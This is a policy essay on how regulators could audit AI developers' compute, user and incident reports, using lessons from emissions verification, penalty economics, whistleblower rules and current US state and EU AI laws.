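Accountants record every transaction twice, a method called double entry. A sale on credit increases both the company's revenue and the amount its customers owe. A company that invents a sale must also invent a debt, and when no customer pays, it has to explain the missing cash. German prosecutors alleged that Wirecard had invented much of its Asian business, though its former chief executive denied the charges. If the prosecutors were right, Wirecard needed assets to match its false profits, and it used its supposed bank balances for this. Double entry didn't prevent the deception, but it meant that Wirecard had to report balances that two banks could disprove.

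| Figure | Second entry | Outside party who can confirm it | Settled standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Every transaction | Banks, customers and suppliers | Yes |
| Training compute | Chip-hours and electricity, if the developer records them | Cloud companies, chip sellers and utilities | Partial: the counting rules conflict |
| Users | Payments, for subscribers only | Banks and card companies, for subscribers only | No |
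| Incidents | None | Victims, if they know an AI system was involved | Legal definitions, but narrow and disputed |

Compute is more like money than deployment or incidents are, because a ledger of chip-hours also has to balance, with declared work and idle time adding up to the chips' total capacity. If regulators agreed on a counting rule and required developers to keep such a ledger, an accounting firm with some technical help could probably audit it. The audit would be weaker for a company like Google, which supplies its own chips and cloud.

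Most users of free chatbots leave records only with the developer and perhaps an app store, so an auditor would depend heavily on the developer's logs. Incidents are even harder to audit, because a developer can leave one out of its report without inventing anything to make the remaining records balance.

Annual audits also suit some claims about AI better than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the system. This is a serious problem for safety claims, but a much smaller one for last year's compute or user totals, because they describe a period that has ended.

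Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to upset them. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when this arrangement changes for pollution auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit regimes, including the one for company accounts. It found that public bodies were more directly involved where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and risks to outsiders were severe and uncertain, but it did not measure which regimes worked best. By its reasoning, private firms under public supervision might check compute ledgers and user counts, while there would be a stronger case for government inspectors to read incident logs themselves.

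## What does the checking of emissions reports show?

Companies have reported greenhouse gas emissions to governments for about two decades, and they calculate most of the totals instead of measuring them. A coal power station can put a meter in its chimney, but it can also multiply the fuel it burned by two laboratory values:

Emissions = tonnes of fuel × heat per tonne × carbon dioxide per unit of heat

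Suppose a power station burns 200,000 tonnes of coal. According to laboratory tests, each tonne gives 25 gigajoules of heat and each gigajoule releases 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the station reports 475,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The hardware estimate of training compute has the same structure, with chip-hours in place of coal and utilisation in place of the laboratory values. Outsiders can confirm the quantity of coal from invoices, much as they can confirm chip-hours from a cloud bill, but the company arranges the laboratory tests itself.

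### Three ways to check a calculated figure

The EU Emissions Trading System makes power stations, factories and airlines hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. Each company first writes a monitoring plan that sets out its fuels, meters and formulas, and a public authority approves it. This stops the company from picking the most convenient method after seeing its total. After the year ends, the company hires an accredited verifier to check its emissions report.

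*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires verifiers to aim for reasonable assurance and to weigh inherent, control and detection risk, as financial auditors do. A verifier must report a breach of the EU's monitoring rules even if the authority approved the monitoring plan that contains it. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra time when the work is more complicated than expected, so the verifier is less likely to cut tests short because of a low fixed fee.

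The materiality level is 5 per cent of reported emissions for small and medium-sized plants, as in the British copy of the rule, Better Regulation's *Article 23 Materiality level*. For plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, it is 2 per cent. A report of 400,000 tonnes can therefore be wrong by up to 20,000 tonnes, but a report of 600,000 tonnes can be wrong by only 12,000. These margins cover mistakes and omissions. The rules separately allow some uncertainty in meters and laboratory tests, so a verified total may be off by more than 5 per cent.

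A smaller error is still material if it could change how the authority treats the report. AI laws could usefully apply the same test to compute figures close to a threshold.

California also requires large emitters to hire accredited verifiers and to change verifier after six years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the US federal programme, decided in 2009 not to require outside verifiers. Instead, a company representative certifies the report, and EPA's software looks for figures that don't fit the plant's earlier reports or those of similar plants. Staff then ask the company about those figures.

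| | EU | California | US federal programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Accredited private verifier | Accredited private verifier | EPA's software and staff |
| Who approves the monitoring plan in advance | Public authority | Nobody | Nobody |
| Outside assurance | Reasonable | Reasonable | None |
| Material error | 5 per cent, or 2 per cent for the largest plants | 5 per cent | No percentage |

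The federal method is cheap, which suits a programme that receives reports from about 8,200 large emitters each year (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). But the software checks only what the company enters, so a false figure that resembles last year's will pass. The method also needs many similar plants for comparison. A regulator with ten AI developers, each using different chips and methods, would have little idea what figure is normal.

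### The federal programme since 2025

On 16 September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of emitter. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to October 2026. In October the agency postponed it again, to 10 March 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, EPA said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments on the proposal and had not prepared its reporting software. The agency has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025. Two environmental groups sued on 22 October over the second delay, and EPA had still not made a final decision on the proposal.

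Some companies that must report asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme. They use the data to satisfy foreign governments and show customers that their products have low emissions. The oil and gas industry has tried to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal system it relies on, according to Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, published by the campaigning news site DeSmog.

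National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* counts at least nine states whose own rules refer to the federal methods. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities doesn't specify a version, so it could become obsolete if EPA repeals the federal rule. California's rule cites dated versions and would remain usable. Colorado relied on EPA's software to collect its reports and had to build its own forms when the software wasn't ready. A state that adopts another government's rule for counting compute should cite a dated version and keep its own means of collecting the figures.

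### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

European and Californian companies choose and pay their verifiers, just as listed companies choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

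The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

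Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

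Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

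The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, made most of the cuts in pollution. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

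Duflo and colleagues can credit these results only to the whole package, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. There is suggestive evidence that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but did not jump at plants under the old system. However, the bonuses began at all these plants at once, so another change at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. There is weaker evidence that back-checks helped by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked under the old system reported more accurately afterwards.

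The parts probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant for a favourable report. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with back-checks. A regulator that copied only the random assignment would have no good evidence that it works alone. The experiment lasted just two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

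### False coal tests in China

China's carbon market is another reason to doubt that changing who pays the verifiers is enough. Its rules let provincial governments hire the firms that verify companies' reports, yet the environment ministry accused some firms of verifying badly and others of fraud.

The market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power generation. As China Daily explains, a power company has to buy allowances if its plants emit more per unit of electricity than a benchmark, so reporting lower emissions saves it money. Also in July, reports emerged that the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou had falsified data for its clients. From October to December, the ministry sent 31 inspection teams to test coal samples and check the figures against other records, according to Dialogue Earth.

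In March 2022 the ministry named Zhongtan Nengtou and three other firms. S&P Global reported that the ministry said Zhongtan Nengtou had tampered with data, forged coal test reports and advised power companies to submit fake coal samples. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* says the list included accusations of inaccurate verification as well as manipulation. Reuters corrected its article *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* to clarify that the firms were not all accused of the same things.

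A false coal test is hard to detect because the other records remain correct. If the laboratory understates the carbon by 10 per cent, the power station in the earlier example reports 427,500 tonnes instead of 475,000, but every coal invoice is still correct, so a verifier who checked only the invoices would find nothing wrong. An AI developer could do the same with utilisation. If its chips ran at 40 per cent and it reported 30, it would understate its compute by a quarter, and the cloud company's invoice would still match the developer's declared chip-hours. The verifier needs to work out utilisation independently, for example from how fast the chips processed tokens.

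China has since tightened its checks. Officials told CGTN (2023) that they had a legal basis for acting against agencies that falsify data, and described supervision at national, provincial and city level. Power companies also upload supporting documents every month. In Chongqing, 32 companies did this in 2024, according to Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*. City reviewers found 286 problems and sent filings back 203 times, or about six times per company. Most of the problems were documents that were incomplete or didn't support the reported figures.

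Those problems look more like poor record-keeping than fraud, but monthly checks catch them while staff can still find the missing documents. AI developers could file chip-hour records monthly too, because an annual auditor might not discover until December that nobody had kept the February logs.

### How honest reports can miss most of the methane

Oil and gas companies leak methane, the main component of natural gas, from wells, tanks and pipelines. The leaks are scattered and irregular, so companies and officials have usually estimated them by counting pieces of equipment and multiplying by an average leak rate. Independent researchers can check these estimates with aircraft instruments that detect methane by the particular wavelengths of infrared light it absorbs.

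In 2018 Alvarez and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the American oil and gas industry released about 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the EPA's estimate. They relied mainly on ground measurements at individual sites, and checked the results against aircraft surveys of whole regions.

Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, found a larger gap. They combined 15 aerial surveys of six regions that produce 52 per cent of onshore American oil and 29 per cent of the gas, and used simulations to add leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. Emissions averaged about three times the official estimate, and ranged from 0.75 per cent of gas production in one region to 9.63 per cent in another. Later in 2024 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, announced that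 it had flown over regions with about 70 per cent of onshore production and measured emissions more than four times EPA's estimate.

These three gaps don't show that the official figures were getting worse, because the studies covered different places and years. The Durango Herald notes that Sherwin's team didn't calculate a national average and had only daytime measurements, and emissions may be lower at night. Technology Networks reported that emissions matched EPA's estimates or fell below them in the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado that the aircraft surveyed. The official method was therefore badly wrong in some regions and adequate in others.

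A few very large leaks account for much of the gap. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that in most cases roughly 1 per cent of sites produce about half of the emissions. Another scientist, who didn't work on the study, told the Associated Press (2024) that most official accounting ignores these sites.

A company that honestly estimates its emissions with a formula can still miss large leaks. Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and ten leak 100 kilograms an hour. The total is 1,990 kilograms an hour, and 1 per cent of the sites produce half of it. Officials measure 50 random sites to set the average leak rate used in the formula. They have about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of missing all ten large leaks. If so, they set the rate at 1 kilogram an hour, and the companies report a total of 1,000 kilograms an hour, about half the true amount. An auditor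 who checked the equipment counts and the arithmetic would approve all the reports, because every company followed the rules and multiplied correctly.

In 2022, Congress created a charge on excess methane, which gave companies more reason to care which formula they used. Congress later cancelled the rule for collecting the charge, and EPA lists that rule as no longer in effect. In September 2025, EPA proposed keeping the reporting duty for some oil and gas companies but suspending it until 2034.

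### Where compute differs from emissions

A developer can also follow a counting rule honestly and report far less computing than its chips performed, for example by leaving out abandoned runs. Gas companies' reports fall short because methane escapes unnoticed, but a developer schedules and pays for the chips it uses, and its engineers can usually find out what every chip was doing. Ignorance is therefore a much weaker excuse for a large gap. Once regulators settle what counts, they can reasonably expect developers to report more accurately than gas companies.

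The European monitoring plan would work well for AI developers. Before a training run begins, a developer could file its counting method, its list of clusters and its way of measuring utilisation, and the auditor could later test whether it followed them. European regulators would often have to check work done abroad, and the EU's carbon border levy is a precedent. The levy charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, and its rules require verifiers to check factories outside the Union. The definitions on EUR-Lex use the same idea of a materiality level, and the rules allow both physical and virtual site visits.

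Emissions reports and AI developers' reports differ most in how well outsiders can measure what is reported. The aircraft measured methane, which the official estimates were supposed to describe. Aircraft can't count computing operations, and power readings and satellite images can't reliably separate training from other work. If every developer left out a third of its training compute, no outside survey could reveal the omission the way Sherwin and colleagues revealed the missing methane.

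The methane researchers also had official estimates to compare with their measurements. American law treats emissions data as public, and the EPA publishes a total for each plant. AI developers keep most of the equivalent information secret.

EPA found a partial solution for companies that didn't want to disclose details such as how much they produced. The companies enter these details into EPA's software, which checks them and calculates the emissions. EPA receives the result but not the sensitive numbers, which the companies must keep. An AI regulator could do the same with parameter and token counts, then publish only the total compute. It should also keep a hash of the inputs so that the developer couldn't substitute different ones if an investigator later asked for them.

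In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was itself a sign of false reporting. A regulator can't look for that pattern among a handful of frontier models, since two or three totals just under 10^26 could easily be a coincidence. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder, because few auditors both understand large training runs and have no ties to the companies that carry them out.

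Back-checks would be easier for AI developers' compute reports. The researchers in Gujarat could repeat only a fifth of the readings, but a regulator with ten developers could have a second team recheck every compute total each year. Unlike the engineering colleges, which could measure waste water again, the team couldn't repeat the original measurement, because the training run would be over. If it only recalculated the total from the developer's logs, it would repeat any error the first auditor had taken from them, so it would need outside records or a partial rerun of the training.

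## When do penalties for false filings make reports honest?

Even good checks miss some false reports, so governments also use penalties to discourage them. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the likely punishment. For a company that cares only about money, a penalty deters a false report if:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

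Suppose regulators detect one false report in ten. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, then has an expected cost of $100,000, so it deters companies that would gain less than that from a false report. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover. At the same detection rate, that fine deters the company from filing a false report if it would gain less than €60 million.

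Better detection can't make up for a fine that is too small. Even if California caught every false report, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a company that gained $2 million from filing one. Large frontier developers have revenue of more than $500 million a year, or more than about $1.4 million a day. If a false report let one of them release a model a few weeks earlier, the extra revenue could easily exceed the fine.

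The 10 per cent detection rate is only an example. If a third of false filings were detected, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the two limits would rise to about $330,000 and €200 million. The formula also leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which may worry a company more than the fine.

### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended this reasoning to offenders who can report themselves. Suppose a company faces a $3 million fine for a violation and a 10 per cent chance of detection. Its expected fine is $300,000. If the state charges only $290,000 when the company confesses, confessing is cheaper. The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because the violation still costs the company nearly as much as before. The state also saves the cost of an investigation.

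Most of the cost of reporting an AI incident comes from lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $5 million if it became public, and reporting it would make it public. If the developer hides the incident and is caught, it pays the $5 million plus California's $1 million fine. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, hiding has an expected cost of $600,000, which is $4.4 million less than reporting. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $45 million to make reporting cheaper.

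The state could instead reduce the cost of reporting. If confidentiality and some protection from liability cut that cost to $500,000, the developer would be better off reporting even under the current fine. This supports the safe harbour that GovAI proposes for early and candid reports. But Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies to companies that know about their violations, and doesn't identify any reason for a developer to look for incidents it hasn't noticed.

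### What the state laws punish

California's ban on false statements covers few subjects. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. A false compute figure in a press release would break the ban only if it were part of such a statement, for example a claim that a model was too small to be dangerous. A false user count would rarely be part of one.

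The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers. A company with less revenue is also forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under this clause if it does. Only the attorney general can sue, and the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

The clause does give the state an indirect way to punish a false compute total. A large developer that secretly trained a second model above 10^26 operations and released it without a transparency report would break the law. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't protect the developer, because it covers statements, not missing documents. But the attorney general would have to prove the true total under a definition that doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs.

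Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

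These changes compound, because fewer auditors and protected informants would probably catch fewer false filings. If the chance of detection fell from 20 to 10 per cent as a result, the largest gain the law deters would have fallen from $2 million to $100,000.

New York and Illinois copied the ban and its exception, but allow penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. New York's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). The state's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced penalties "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed for the cut.

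New York's original ban, as National Law Review summarised it, applied to developers who knowingly made false statements or material omissions in any document they produced under the act. It would have covered a false compute figure in a required document, but the state would have had to prove that the company knew the figure was false. The amended ban doesn't require such proof, but it covers only catastrophic risk and safety frameworks.

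Both states have another clause that could be more useful against false figures. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership, and they face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to correct false information in it. The clause has no good-faith exception and doesn't require the error to be material. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York's office can decide what the statement must contain. The Illinois agency can too, so either state could probably add a compute or user figure without a new law. But a false figure that stayed on file for a year would cost at most $365,000, or about six hours' revenue for the smallest company covered.

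### What Europe punishes

The European Union's clause is broader and allows larger fines. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, or that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Incomplete" would cover an answer that contains only true statements but omits the main fact, as Cruise's crash reports did.

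The Act requires compute figures in a model's technical documentation, so a false figure there would probably break the rules even if nobody had asked for it. Developers can be penalised for negligent errors as well as deliberate ones, but a careful estimate within the Commission's 30 per cent margin should be safe. The Commission can punish a false user count only if it requested the number, so the clause doesn't cover an exaggerated count at a product launch.

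| Law | Maximum fine | False compute figure | False user figure | Unreported incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Only as part of a claim about catastrophic risk or the safety framework | Same | Yes, if it meets the narrow definition |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as California, plus $1,000 a day if the state adds the figure to its form | Same | Yes, if it meets the narrow definition |
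| European Union | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Yes, in required documents or answers to a request | Yes, in answers to a request | Yes, for models under the safety duties |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and requires the answer to be correct, complete and not misleading. If the Commission closes a case because of false information, it can reopen it, so a company can't safely end an investigation by lying.

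Regulators have had little time to use these powers, and only the Californian and European ones are in force so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework promised. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can benefit from vague wording. The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks is too recent to show how courts will treat false statements.

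### Facebook's €110 million fine

The European Commission has punished false answers in merger reviews for years. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

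The fine was about 0.4 per cent of Facebook's revenue for 2016, although the law allowed up to 1 per cent for each of two violations. It was well under 1 per cent of the $19 billion price Facebook had announced for WhatsApp. The false answers may have gained Facebook little, since the Commission said it would have approved the deal anyway. But the case suggests actual fines can be far below the maximum. At 0.4 per cent, the company with a €20 billion turnover would pay €80 million, and a 10 per cent chance of detection would deter only false filings that gain it less than €8 million, instead of €60 million.

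Facebook's answer became doubtful when WhatsApp announced a feature that depended on the matching. In a similar case, the Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 for saying that it had no larger offshore wind turbine in development. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was already offering one to customers. A developer that understates its training compute doesn't have to announce anything that contradicts the figure, so catching it would depend more on outside records or an employee who reports it.

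### Securities cases and executives' signatures

American securities law covers some figures that the state AI laws miss. It forbids companies from misleading investors about anything important to investment decisions, which can include user numbers and computing power. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

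Some founders face criminal charges, not just fines. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors did the work by hand. Such cases give developers a reason not to inflate their user counts. They do less to deter a company from understating its compute to a regulator, unless investors also rely on that figure.

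Investors can also sue, even when a regulator lacks the staff or the will to bring a case. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 class actions over AI-related claims in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

A fine on a company mostly hurts its shareholders, who may have known nothing about the false report. After the Enron scandal, Congress therefore made executives personally responsible for what their companies report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify in each annual and quarterly report that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement. They must also certify that they have set up and tested controls over the information in it. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act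 was wilful.

Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. The act's duty to test controls helps, because an executive who avoids learning about a problem may still have signed a false statement about the controls.

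The frontier AI laws don't require executives to certify their company's reports, though Illinois requires the lead outside auditor to sign the annual audit. Lawmakers could require a developer's head of computing to certify the compute total and the controls behind it. If OpenAI lists its shares, the existing Sarbanes-Oxley Act would require its executives to certify any user count in its annual report.

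### Employees who know the figure is false

Employees can raise the chance of detection because some have seen the true figures. Suppose 20 people know that a compute total is false and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. If only three people know, it is 14 per cent. But colleagues have the same fears and often own stock in the company, so the true chance for the larger group is probably lower than 64 per cent.

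In Dyck and colleagues' earlier study of who exposes corporate fraud, employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said their employer had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

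California's AI law protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a catastrophic danger. According to FindLaw, if the employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

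Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits covered employees to staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who manages the chip cluster or an analyst who counts users usually wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, but a misleading user count might not break any law.

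Illinois protects the same group of employees and also lets them report to its emergency agency. New York's act has no whistleblower section, as Davis Wright Tremaine note, although the original version had one. New York's labour law already protects employees and contractors who report violations, so the omission matters less than it seems. The EU has applied its general whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors, to the AI Act since August 2026.

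Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would work much better in Europe than in California. The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. Thirty per cent of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI engineer earns in a year. The same share of a €600 million fine would be €180 million.

### Would heavier fines make companies say less?

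Companies can also avoid penalties for false statements by making fewer statements. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. Suppose an honest statement has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a fine because it later turns out to be wrong. The expected cost of making it is up to $20,000 if the maximum fine is $1 million, and up to €12 million if the maximum is €600 million. Few voluntary disclosures are worth €12 million to a company.

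Lawyers already advise companies to be less specific. Pao and colleagues recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a formal definition. They cite an investor lawsuit against General Motors and Cruise over statements about driverless cars. In March 2025 the court allowed claims based on the term "Level 4" to proceed because an engineering standard defines it, but rejected those based on "fully driverless". Following this advice is sensible for a company, but it makes the company's statements harder for anyone else to check.

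The objection is strongest for voluntary statements. SB 53 requires little detail in a transparency report and only encourages developers to add more, so a cautious company can leave out the extra detail. The objection is much weaker for figures the law requires, because omitting one is itself a violation. A legislature that wants reliable compute totals could therefore require them under a stated counting rule and set heavy fines for false ones, while keeping a generous good-faith exception for everything a developer volunteers.

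Companies also need some protection for honest mistakes in required reports, especially when the deadline is short. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticised the original law for apparently offering no safe harbour to a company that files a preliminary incident report in good faith and later corrects it. The amended law lets developers file corrected reports, but doesn't guarantee that a correction will reduce the penalty. Following Kaplow and Shavell, New York could fine a company little or nothing for an error it corrects before anyone asks about it, and keep the full fine for errors that others find.

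## Who checks AI developers now, and what can they see?

A fine for false filings deters developers only if someone checks the filings. Outside evaluators already test how AI models behave, and from 2028 auditors will check whether large developers comply with Illinois's safety law. Few of these evaluators and auditors are responsible for checking compute totals or user counts, even where their access would let them.

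| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Access | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Enough to judge compliance and internal controls | Redacted report with a summary |
| California's voluntary audits | Developer | Developer | By agreement | Audit report; credentialed auditors also report to the state each year on their methods and funding |
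| California's November 2026 proposal | Perhaps the state | Developers | Sufficient access to models | Unredacted findings for regulators |
| EU evaluation | European Commission | Probably the Commission | Up to every level of access that employees have to the model | No duty to publish |
| White House accord | Developer | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer or the evaluator | No common standard | Whatever the two sides agree |

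### Illinois and California

Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues). The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, explains each deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, so an investigator could ask for the redacted passages later.

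California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit in the state must register, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the developer in the past 12 months. They must describe the limits of the audit in their report and keep the evidence for ten years.

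The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risk. The state will call them independent verification organizations (IVOs). The signed law puts the existing Government Operations Agency in charge of credentialing. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a new commission to write the standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

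SB 813 also gives companies a legal reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers aren't sure what that phrase means, but a favourable audit would presumably help the developer more than a critical one, which gives companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

On 18 September the governor issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors during 2027. The order also asked experts to consider stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside developers' offices and having them verify transparency reports.

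The state published the resulting recommendations in November. Licensed IVOs would turn state safety standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that officials might themselves assign the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that wasn't independent enough. The recommendations will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

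### European experts with employee-level access

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, allows much deeper access than the American arrangements provide for. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so the provider can't learn the tests and train the model to pass them.

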